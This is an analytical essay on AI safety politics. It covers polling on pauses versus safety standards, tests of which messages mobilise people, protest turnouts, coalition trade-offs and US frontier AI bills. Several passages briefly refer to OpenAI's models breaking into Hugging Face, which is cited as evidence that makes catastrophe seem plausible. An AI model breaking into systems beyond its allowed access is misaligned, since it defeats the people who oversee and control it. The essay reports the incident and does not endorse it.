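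This evidence supports standards better than it supports a pause. Safety rules might shrink the United States' lead, but halting while China continued could eliminate it, and the pollsters did not ask about a unilateral halt. PauseAI and MIRI want a treaty instead, so they need public support for international rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested attitudes to international rules in seven countries. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. By varying these features independently, the researchers could measure how much each one changed a proposal's chances of being chosen.

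Putting safety ahead of innovation raised the chance that people would choose a proposal by 12 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 56%. The other two features made about a quarter as much difference. The preference for safety was clear in six countries, but in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international ones. China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for a treaty, were the only ones where people did not favour international rules. None of the invented proposals included a halt.

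The AI Policy Institute found more American support for working with other countries, although only on shared safety standards. After reading arguments for and against, 55% were in favour and 26% opposed. Among Republicans, 49% were in favour and 33% opposed.

### Who answers and who asks

Like many pollsters, the AI Policy Institute found its respondents through opt-in panels of people who sign up to take surveys. It weighted the results to match the electorate in gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, but people who join such panels may differ from others of the same age and education. The survey's margin of error, 4.2 percentage points, doesn't cover that difference. In 2023 the institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions and got similar answers, which is only partly reassuring because YouGov also relies on people who sign up.

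A probability panel avoids much of this problem by recruiting people at random. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the September AP-NORC poll, which used such a panel and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. Together with the poll's result on human control, this makes it unlikely that the general wish for caution is a product of opt-in panels. AP-NORC did not ask people to compare a pause with standards, so the ranking still rests on opt-in respondents. An error of a few points could not reverse a result of 66% to 21%, but it could matter for the 47% to 38% result on data centres.

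Few respondents know much about the technology. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey in which 5,154 adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48% right on average, about the same as guessing. People can sensibly want safety rules without understanding how AI works, just as they do for medicines. But their preference between a pause and guardrails may change once they hear what each would involve.

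Some evidence suggests that support for regulation holds up when people hear the opposing arguments. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) surveyed 1,202 adults. They found the argument that rules could harm innovation fairly persuasive, but majorities in both parties still favoured all five regulatory proposals tested. By contrast, Verasight asked about a pause without mentioning any drawbacks.

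Many sponsors also want a particular answer. The Future of Life Institute published its autumn 2025 poll three days before it launched its call to prohibit superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute advocates "a more cautious path", according to TIME's 2024 article *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. Its director, Daniel Colson, said in the article that people wanted neither to stop AI nor to give the industry free rein, and that they overwhelmingly chose a third path with guardrails when his polls offered one. The 2026 survey included that option again.

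He may be right about what people want, but a middle option tends to look reasonable whatever it contains, and a pollster decides whether to include one. The Australian foundation Minderoo (2026) found that a balance between safety and innovation was the most popular approach to regulation. When it removed that option, 69% chose strict rules over minimal ones.

Sponsors also choose how to describe the results. In a memo for the centrist think tank Third Way, Whittaker concludes that voters want to "manage AI, not stop it" and reject extremes. One of the memo's examples is a pause on building data centres until there are AI regulations, but 65% of respondents supported that pause. Third Way counts it as unpopular because most other policies in the poll had more support.

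The AI Policy Institute says that it generally presented each option with the strongest objection to it. It published its questions in full, and several do include such objections, but the three on guardrails, the ban and no regulation don't. These three also come after the statements about losing control and off-switches. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, those statements could have made them more likely to support both guardrails and the ban.

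### Two strategies from one ranking

Opponents could use the ranking to defeat a pause by offering standards instead, which two thirds of voters would accept, based on the AI Policy Institute's figures. The standards would probably have to be compulsory, because voters preferred required reviews of new models to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. But they might not have to be strong. A legislator could use the word "guardrails" for a law that only made companies publish a safety plan. The institute never asked voters to choose between the ban and weak standards, so its survey doesn't show how many would mind the difference.

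Campaigners for a pause can take the same ranking as a reason to open with the stronger demand. If theirs is the only serious bill, voters who dislike the lack of regulation have a reason to support it, and its opponents may have to propose standards to win those voters back.

In both cases the country ends up with standards and no pause. The cases differ in what would have happened without the campaign. Congress might have passed the same standards anyway, or stronger ones if campaigners had spent their effort on them, or it might have done nothing. Nobody has tested these possibilities, and a survey of preferences taken at one moment can't show which is right. An experiment could show some people a campaign for a pause, others a campaign for standards and others neither, then ask all of them which rules they would accept. That would measure only how voters respond, and legislators might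 bargain quite differently.

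## What moves people to act

Voters who tell pollsters they want AI guardrails or a ban may never tell their representatives. PauseAI and the coalition behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration both need mobilisation, which means getting people to sign, write, march, donate or vote as well as agree.

### Why agreement is not enough

People act on few of their opinions. Which ones they act on depends partly on salience, meaning how important they think an issue is compared with others. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that Europeans and Americans rank AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Someone with time to write one letter to a politician will therefore probably write about an issue other than AI.

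Acting also takes effort. Signing online takes a minute and an email address, while a march can take most of a day. People often act because someone they trust has asked them to. Trippenbach and colleagues cite 1940s research that found conversations with respected community members were the main influence on how people voted. John Sherman of GuardRail Now told Transformer that the safety movement should therefore recruit "regular people" to speak in their own communities.

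The argument that changes someone's mind may not be the one that gets them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Chatbots talked to participants about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, while a control group chatted about something neutral. The petition conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. Participants counted as signers only if they entered a name and email address on a separate website.

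Filling the conversation with facts about the issue changed opinions the most. But in the second experiment it was the least effective of eight strategies at increasing signatures, adding 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for getting people to plan how they would act. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who already did.

The researchers found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinion and its effect on petition signing. They could compare only 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment and eight in the other, so they might have missed a moderate correlation. They also paid their participants, none of the petitions concerned AI, and signing a petition is about the easiest political act there is. Still, if the same holds for AI, campaigners whose cause already has majority support may gain more by asking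 supporters to act than by persuading more people.

### The Seismic message test

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the Seismic Foundation, surveyed 1,063 people online on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which dangers would make Americans act on AI. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. A typical respondent saw each message about three times.

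A message's score rises when people pick it as the best of the four and falls when they pick it as the worst. A score of zero means people picked it as best and worst about equally often.

| Theme | How its messages did |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score |
| Children | High, and the most consistent from one message to the next |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, and strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
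| Inequality | Often picked as least compelling, but did well among people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Low because of one unpopular message about an AI therapist; about zero without it |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score |

The theme of a message mattered more than its style. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. In their abstract, Trippenbach and colleagues call it the worst theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates their results.

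The test did not measure behaviour, since nobody signed or wrote anything, and it is not a good measure of how many people intend to act. Respondents had to pick a favourite and a worst message even if none of the 18 would move them, or all of them would. Warnings about extinction may therefore still have an effect despite coming last, and warnings about jobs may not have a large one despite coming first. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

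A movement also doesn't recruit the average American. If a warning about extinction had no effect on 99 people but made the hundredth a full-time organiser, it would do very badly in this test and still be worth using. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that such warnings moved the people now in AI safety, whom they consider unusual.

Their paper also draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty per cent were concerned about what AI would do to relationships and 57% about jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about a child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

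The researchers sorted respondents into 20 groups by their answers to 15 questions about AI and society, then looked for groups that were both worried and politically active. They recommend two groups above all. "Tech-Positive Urbanites", about 20 million people across the five countries, use AI eagerly, protest more than most and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians", about 31 million, are older and better off, and they vote and sign petitions. They feel fairly safe in their own jobs but worry about society and future generations, which complicates the idea that people act mainly in response to dangers to themselves.

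Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the extinction argument does badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They concede that they have no direct experiments on AI to support this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides a small piece of evidence against it. At a Harvard talk and discussion on the subject, the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50% to 70%, so they evidently did not recoil from the argument when someone took the time to make it. However, these people had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and the survey measured beliefs, not actions.

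### A randomised trial in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, has since run a stronger test. In its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab planned to show different groups of people different harms from AI, then measure both what they said they would do and what they did, such as signing a petition.

The lab ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a blog post by a technology founder. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, lost jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

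The post misreports one of the Seismic paper's three psychological explanations, so its account of the trial may contain errors too. The index appears to be a relative scale, with the highest-scoring theme set at 100. If so, it doesn't show how many more people environmental harm would move to act than extinction would. The petition figure combines all participants, so it doesn't show which harm produced the most signatures.

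Even so, extinction ranked at or near the bottom in both the American and British studies, which used quite different methods. Jobs ranked first in the American study, which had no environmental theme. In Britain, the environment was the strongest theme, and jobs came well behind it.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), the lab had already put anger first among five ingredients of a successful movement. But the trial randomly assigned people to harms, not emotions, so those who got angry may already have been more willing to act. If anger does drive action, that is a problem for PauseAI, which deliberately keeps its distance from general anger at AI.

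Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about immediate harms and warning about catastrophe. The same post describes experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms.

### Making catastrophe believable

The order of the arguments may also matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July and mid-August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to record their reactions as they listen.

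The script Engagious recommends begins with harms people already recognise, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy. It then describes OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, moves on to catastrophes AI might cause, and ends with what the government should do.

The July script asked people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with the story of the break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

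The script's six measures were government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a kill switch, tighter controls on chip exports, freedom for states to pass their own laws, and more local say over data centres. Conservatives accepted the measures grudgingly but preferred them to "more regulation", a phrase they associated with bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. In July, participants backed the measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners for rules like these may not need to convince anyone that AI poses a risk of extinction.

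A larger British study also supports being specific. For *UK Compass*, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,774 adults and tested five policy messages. The most persuasive named someone responsible, a concrete consequence and a clear remedy. Hopeful messages without a plan did well while people were listening but lost their appeal on reflection. The five messages also differed in subject, so their structure may not fully explain the results.

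Focus groups are good for finding out how people reason, which phrases irritate them and what objections they raise. They can't show how many Americans would react the same way, because the participants are few and aren't chosen at random. Engagious did not include the number of participants or their dial scores in its summary.

The difference between July and August suggests that the story had an effect, but it doesn't isolate that effect because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. In August, Engagious admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and called AI "dehumanizing" instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI and found most of its arguments weak, but the industry could probably write a better one.

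### What campaigns have drawn

Real campaigns show what people do, but rarely why. PauseAI's London march in February 2026 drew 300 people, and da Rui and Fournes called it the largest AI safety protest to date. They see protests mainly as a way to show politicians how many people care, and by that standard a turnout of 300 in a city of nine million is weak.

In San Francisco the main organiser has been Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi. In July its only demand was that the head of every major laboratory promise to pause if all the others credibly did the same, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) lists three demands by September: a pause, a global treaty and a local state of emergency.

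A new organisation, Irreplaceable, called a nationwide walkout in October to demand a freeze on AI development. Its founders came from climate groups, civil rights organisations and national unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), and rallies took place in 50 cities and campuses.

Estimates of the same crowd can differ by a factor of two. Financial Express put the July march at about 400 people, while the Hindustan Times headline was *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. For September, Africanews reported "dozens", and Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen.

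| Protest in 2026 | Main demand | People |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, London, February | A pause | 300 |
| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, a Saturday in March | A pause if all laboratories join | A few dozen to 200 |
| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, Saturday 11 July | A pause if all laboratories join | 200 to 400 |
| Stop the AI Race, San Francisco, Thursday 17 September | A pause and a global treaty | About two dozen |
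| Irreplaceable, San Francisco, Tuesday 20 October | A freeze until there are rules | About two dozen |

The drop in turnout after July may be mostly due to scheduling, since the two larger San Francisco marches were on Saturdays and the two smaller ones on working days. But the Hugging Face break-in became public between the July and September marches, and it did not draw a large crowd in September. Such a story can horrify people in a focus group, but it has little effect on people who never hear it.

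Despite its broad set of founders, Irreplaceable drew no bigger a crowd in San Francisco than Stop the AI Race had a month earlier. But San Francisco was only one of 50 sites, and a poor test of a national campaign. *From classrooms to State House* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reported that in Boston, students walked out of Northeastern University and the president of the state teachers' union joined the protest. The organisers there wanted a freeze on AI development, while the union president asked for "educators, not ed-tech".

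Far more people have signed statements than have marched. The superintelligence statement has 71,000 signatures, nearly 180 times the highest attendance estimate for any of these marches, and the 2023 pause letter had 27,000. *Pacing the Frontier* has only about 1,300 individual signers, but it came from a single industry. The Pro-Human AI Declaration has only about 900, but 313 organisations also support it. These totals don't allow a fair comparison of support for each demand, because the texts differed in publicity, audience and time to gather signatures.

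Team Human probably has the greatest reach of any campaign, as its creators have more than 300 million subscribers between them. Its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* lists Mark Rober, with 83 million, and the science channel Kurzgesagt, with 26 million. The total counts people more than once if they follow several of the channels, and subscribers won't necessarily sign a pledge. But even one signature for every thousand subscriptions would make 300,000, more than four times the total for the superintelligence statement.

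Team Human asks signers for a postal code so it can send each signature to the right representative, and the Center for AI Safety planned to deliver the pledge to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. Team Human departs from the order of the Engagious script by opening its website with the loss of human control and a warning that AI could be the last thing that ever happens to humanity, and turning only later to everyday harms such as fake content and scams. But it does rely on people viewers already know and like.

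### Comparing demands instead of reasons

All the tests in this section compare reasons for worrying about AI, and none compares a pause with shared principles or compulsory standards. Seismic's respondents weighed six reasons for the same general kinds of action, Social Change Lab offered a petition for regulation, and Engagious attached similar measures to each script.

A campaign can combine almost any reason with any demand. The creators behind Team Human all ask for a global slowdown, but one signed to protect the environment, another to fight misinformation and a third because of the escaped models. Irreplaceable's supporters carried signs about water while calling for a freeze. Amodei uses fears of catastrophe to argue for mandatory testing. So the poor results for extinction are a reason to be careful about how campaigners justify a pause, but they are not evidence against asking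 for one, or evidence that a list of 33 principles would bring out more people.

The blog post on the British trial compares PauseAI's 300 marchers with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. It treats the difference as proof that extinction is the wrong message, but the campaigns differed in more than their message. Signing is easier than marching. The petition also asked local officials to reject one building, while PauseAI wants a treaty among the world's governments, so people may have signed because they could win.

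There is a little direct testimony about demands. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) says that a clear demand which companies could conceivably meet was appealing, while a vague march against AI would not have been. This supports PauseAI's view that a single demand is easier to organise around, but it is one marcher's opinion, and people who stayed at home because they found the demand too narrow are less likely to have written about it.

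An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would randomly give each participant either no reason for concern or one of three (lost jobs, harm to children or loss of control). Separately, they would assign one of four demands (a pause, a prohibition on superintelligence, mandatory standards or a set of shared principles), making 16 combinations. The petitions would all be real and have the same sponsor. Participants could then sign, write to their representative in their own words, donate part of their fee or attend a local meeting, where the researchers would check who turned up.

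Averaging over the reasons would show which demand moves the most people to act, while comparing each combination of reason and demand would show whether some reasons work better with particular demands. Someone worried about her job might sign for compulsory standards but not see how a pause in training frontier models would help her, or she might think only a pause would help.

The study would have to be large. If a quarter of people signed one petition and 30% signed another, researchers would need about 1,250 people for each demand to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If 1% came to a meeting for one demand and 2% for another, they would need about 2,300 for each, or more than 9,000 across all the demands. Attendance is still the better measure because a movement depends on the few people who attend.

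Campaigns could run a cheaper version on their own mailing lists by randomly varying which demand each supporter receives. But the people on PauseAI's list already support a pause, so their responses could reveal little about what would move a teacher or a churchgoer who has never heard of the idea.

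## What a broad coalition gives up, and whom a narrow demand leaves out

Campaigners who find a demand that moves people still need allies, and alliances require compromise. A safety group that works with unions and parents' organisations may have to oppose a bill it would otherwise support. A group that insists on one demand loses people who share its fears but disagree with its remedy.

### One word, several meanings

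Almost everyone can support keeping AI under human control, partly because the phrase can mean so many things. The AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance held together by a word that its members understand differently. Critch (2023), in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, argues that such an alliance grows because of the confusion, since each meaning of the word brings in people who would otherwise have formed a smaller group. Asking what the word means threatens the alliance, because a clear answer would split its members into factions. They may avoid the question deliberately or out of habit.

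Critch's own example is consciousness. Between 2008 and 2018 he asked about 30 people, mostly academics, what they meant by it. He remembers 17 different answers, ranging from noticing one's own thoughts to sensing where one's limbs are. When he told people what others had answered, they seemed surprised more than 80% of the time. He took few notes and wrote the results down from memory. The interviews are decent evidence that people use one word for many things, but they don't show that the confusion holds an alliance together.

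Critch suggests that "safety" and "alignment" may work the same way, and "control" fits the pattern at least as well. An engineer may take it to mean that the people running a system can switch it off. A union may take it to mean that voters decide, through their government, what AI companies can do. For an alignment researcher, it may mean that a system reliably pursues the goals people intended.

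A measure can address an engineer's concern about whether anyone can control AI without addressing a union's concern about who controls it, and the reverse is also true. A company could install an off-switch that only its chief executive may use, which would satisfy the engineer but leave the union no better off. A government could take over every laboratory and keep training systems that nobody knows how to align. The union might worry more about a perfectly aligned system that served one company than about an unreliable one.

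Such differences can stay hidden until somebody drafts a law. Xi Jinping and the American Federation of Teachers have both endorsed human control of AI, but they presumably disagree about which humans should have it. The Pro-Human AI Declaration reduces this ambiguity by listing an off-switch and democratic authority as separate principles, so signers can see that others want both. But signers endorse only the declaration's spirit, so some ambiguity remains.

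A broad alliance doesn't have to depend on confusion. The signers of the superintelligence statement had varied reasons, but all of them could see that it asked for a prohibition. In *Conflationary Alliances*, the introduction to his series on the subject, Critch argues that organisers of alliances that do use an ambiguous word should tell members openly that others may mean something different by it, and that each meaning deserves to be taken seriously. Members may lose some enthusiasm, but they will be less shocked by the first draft law.

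### Does the public have to understand superintelligence?

A broad coalition may also leave campaigners little time to explain the danger they fear most. In a 2026 online exchange about big-tent protests, one sceptic argued that only radical measures would help substantially, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and negotiating an international pause with China. In the sceptic's view, politicians are unlikely to go that far to protect jobs or copyright, but they might if they and the public understood that companies are trying to build superintelligence without a reliable way to control it.

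The sceptic finds this very hard to explain because audiences, and even people at AI companies, tend to picture a much better chatbot. Talking about present harms unconnected to the alignment problem therefore seems to distract more than it helps.

The person making this argument would think differently if effective policies were already politically feasible and lacked only a large enough coalition. Much of the dispute about breadth is therefore about whether moderate measures work. A union that has never thought about superintelligence can help pass requirements for outside audits. That help is valuable if audits would greatly reduce the risk, but much less so if only a halt would be enough.

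The claim about distraction is also untested. In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading about existential risk did not make people care less about immediate harms, but the sceptic worries that attention to immediate harms will make people care less about existential risk.

### An invented example of a veto

Suppose an AI safety group, a teachers' union and a parents' group form a coalition and agree to back a bill only if it leaves no member worse off. Congress is considering two bills. One requires outside audits of frontier AI but overrides some state laws that protect children. The other requires labels on AI-generated content. Each group scores both bills against current law, which counts as zero. The scores are invented.

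| Bill | AI safety group | Teachers' union | Parents' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits, with some state laws overridden | +8 | 0 | −2 |
| Labels on AI content | +1 | +1 | +2 |

The coalition backs the labels and drops the audits, although the safety group would gain eight times as much from the audits. The parents have a good reason to object to the audits, because they would be giving something up for someone else's benefit.

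Vetoes become more likely as a coalition grows. If each member had a 20% chance of losing out from a given bill, independently of the others, three members could all support about half of all bills, and ten members only about a tenth. Real allies often have similar interests, so the drop would be less steep.

The safety group could ask the bill's sponsors to exempt child-protection laws. If that raised the parents' score to zero and lowered the safety group's by a point, the whole coalition could support the audits. The group could also hold out for a better bill. Suppose it hopes for one worth 10 points, and accepting the audits now would rule that bill out. Ignoring any harm from delay, it should wait only if it thinks the chance of getting the better bill is above 80%.

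### What the Great American AI Act offered

Safety groups in Washington faced a similar choice in June 2026. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. They wanted comments before introducing it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026).

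The draft offered a lot on frontier safety. Its main duties applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). These companies would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. They could face civil penalties and court orders if they failed to comply (Office of Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates AI systems, would receive $100 million a year and license the auditors.

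In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), who works on catastrophic risks at the Institute for Law & AI, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed. California, New York and Illinois already had similar laws, but Bullock thinks federal agencies could make such rules work much better. In Illinois, AI companies will pay their own auditors under vague standards, so auditors could end up competing to cause the least trouble. In California, Elon Musk's xAI complies by publishing a bare-bones safety plan. The draft would have let federal officials set minimum standards for both plans and audits.

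Bullock also found weaknesses in the draft. An auditor could recommend better safeguards, but the draft didn't clearly require the company to adopt them. It protected employees who reported a breach of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal.

In exchange, the draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing or passing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Laws that apply to everyone would have survived, as would rules for AI already in use. But it was hard to tell development from use. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. California once banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and the Supreme Court ruled against the ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let the state do.

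Bullock thinks that, by that reasoning, the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have overridden laws on children's chatbots, if companies could obey them only by training the chatbots differently. Trahan's office named fewer laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office listed the frontier safety laws of the three states, a California law on training data and parts of another on watermarks.

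### Why safety groups opposed it

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), one of the most prominent AI safety groups in Washington, immediately opposed the draft. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that state lawmakers had protected families for two decades while Congress stalled. Restricting them would be "a generational mistake", he said in a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Encode, which later helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, joined ARI, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and others to gather thousands of petitions from Massachusetts voters, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*.

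Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent also objected, in a letter to Congress on 16 June. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they warned against freezing state laws while the technology was changing so fast. MacKenzie quotes their fear that technology companies would use the clause in court against laws it was never meant to cover. They also complained that the draft provided no federal framework to replace state protections. This was fair on child safety, for which the draft had no rules, but on frontier safety it would have replaced state rules with stronger ones.

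Groups outside AI safety had similar reasons. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objected to relying on a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections. A joint letter of 18 June, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), conceded that transparency from the largest developers was worth having but said Congress could pass transparency requirements on their own merits. According to the copy published by Check My Ads, the signers wanted a federal floor that states could build on. They included the American Federation of Teachers, which had also signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

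Congress could have passed the safety rules separately, but Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Without preemption, the bill might have lost its Republican sponsor.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also thought the safety rules themselves were too weak. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published that summer, it objected that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

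### Leicht's complaint

Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks safety groups made two tactical decisions. They expected a better deal later, and they had committed themselves to a very broad alliance to defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Most of their allies would never accept preemption in return for rules on frontier AI.

He worries that AI safety advocates will behave like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat". He points to ARI's advertisements against Trahan, which by his account left out the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a vigil for dead children.

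Leicht does not call either decision unreasonable, and he admits that the draft was very unlikely to pass. He worries more about the effect on other politicians. A member of Congress who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the coalition about copyright or privacy has now seen what can happen to someone who proposes a trade.

The case only partly fits the invented example. Bullock was writing about catastrophic risk, not on behalf of unions or parents, but he also judged the draft harmful overall as written. States had passed AI laws much more easily than Congress had, and if they could not respond to new dangers until 2029, the country might be stuck with rules designed for the models of 2026. A safety group could therefore have opposed the draft on safety grounds alone.

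The alliance probably had more influence on how ARI fought the draft. Bullock wanted to repair the draft, and he thought most of the AI safety community would support, or at least stop opposing, a version that replaced only the states' frontier safety laws. If Leicht describes the advertisements accurately, Massachusetts voters would not have learned of such a bargain from them.

### What became of the draft

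Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft. Saxena reports that 11 bills carrying most of its contents cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Jay Obernolte, 2026).

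After seven weeks of comments, they had narrowed the preemption considerably. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes which state laws it would now override and says protections for minors would remain. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that developers would have much less time to report an incident.

| | Great American AI Act, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
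|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Any that specifically regulate AI development | New duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Money for the federal office | $100 million a year | Not settled |

Large developers would also need an annual audit, with a redacted report made public, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicts that the implementing office would be weaker than the one in the June draft.

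Several critics came to support the new bill. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, quotes Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, calling it "meaningfully better", and Bullock calling it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere. Leicht thought it "worth going for". Trahan's office chose favourable comments, but Calvin and Bullock had both seriously objected to the June draft. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the earlier preemption, endorsed the bill in August, according to Capitol Releases.

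Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the changes but wanted more. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that state laws would lapse immediately, while the new market for auditors would take years to develop. He also objected to letting developers decide for themselves whether to release a dangerous model, although the government could step in to halt it. These objections mostly concern frontier safety. Because the preemption was narrower, ARI had less need to argue on its partners' behalf.

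On 19 November Trahan went further and published an outline under which state laws stronger than the federal one would survive, which is the floor the June letter had asked for. Ten days later the full text was still not public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The text may be hard to write, because someone will have to decide whether a state law that is stricter in one respect and looser in another counts as stronger.

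The bill's prospects are unclear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress that month. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably prefer the party's own AI framework to Trahan's deal with a Republican.

The groups that held out can fairly say that the offer improved twice in less than six months. They can't take all the credit, because people like Bullock had pressed for repairs, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and the election had left Trahan's party with less need to compromise. The improved bill also won't protect anyone until Congress passes it. In the invented example, this would mean that the safety groups may now have an offer worth more than 8 points but haven't received any of those points yet.

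### Tegmark's two camps

A campaign with a single demand avoids most of this bargaining, but it has to decide what to do about sympathisers who won't support the demand. In October 2025, just after the Future of Life Institute published its superintelligence statement, its president, Max Tegmark, asked them to choose a side. His *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* divided the field into a camp that wanted to "race to superintelligence safely" and a camp that didn't want to race at all. People in the first camp, he wrote, think superintelligence is inevitable and would rather their own company or country built it first.

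Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the statement, and none did. He found that most politicians recognised only two positions, for AI and against it, and so missed a serious disagreement among people who all considered AI dangerous. He thought that those who wanted to race preferred voluntary commitments, while those who opposed racing wanted binding standards like the ones for medicines.

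That last claim looks weaker now. Dario Amodei did not sign the statement, but he now proposes mandatory testing. Whether someone signed is a good predictor of support for a prohibition but a poor predictor of willingness to accept binding law.

Some readers objected that Tegmark was helping to create the division he described. One worried that naming the camps would make them more real and leave less room for nuanced views, and thought the title, which does ask readers to pick a side, encouraged polarisation. Another defended the post for breaking up a conflationary alliance, in which the term "AI safety" covered both people trying to prevent superintelligence and people trying to build it. This reader thought the two efforts would have very different outcomes, and if that is right, the movement lost only the appearance of unity.

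But the replies also came from people who did not fit either camp:

- A signer of the 2023 extinction statement would have signed the call for a prohibition if it had not required public support. This person pointed out that the public had once opposed smallpox vaccines and seat belts.
- Someone at OpenAI supported thoughtful regulation but expected a vague ban to drive development into secrecy.
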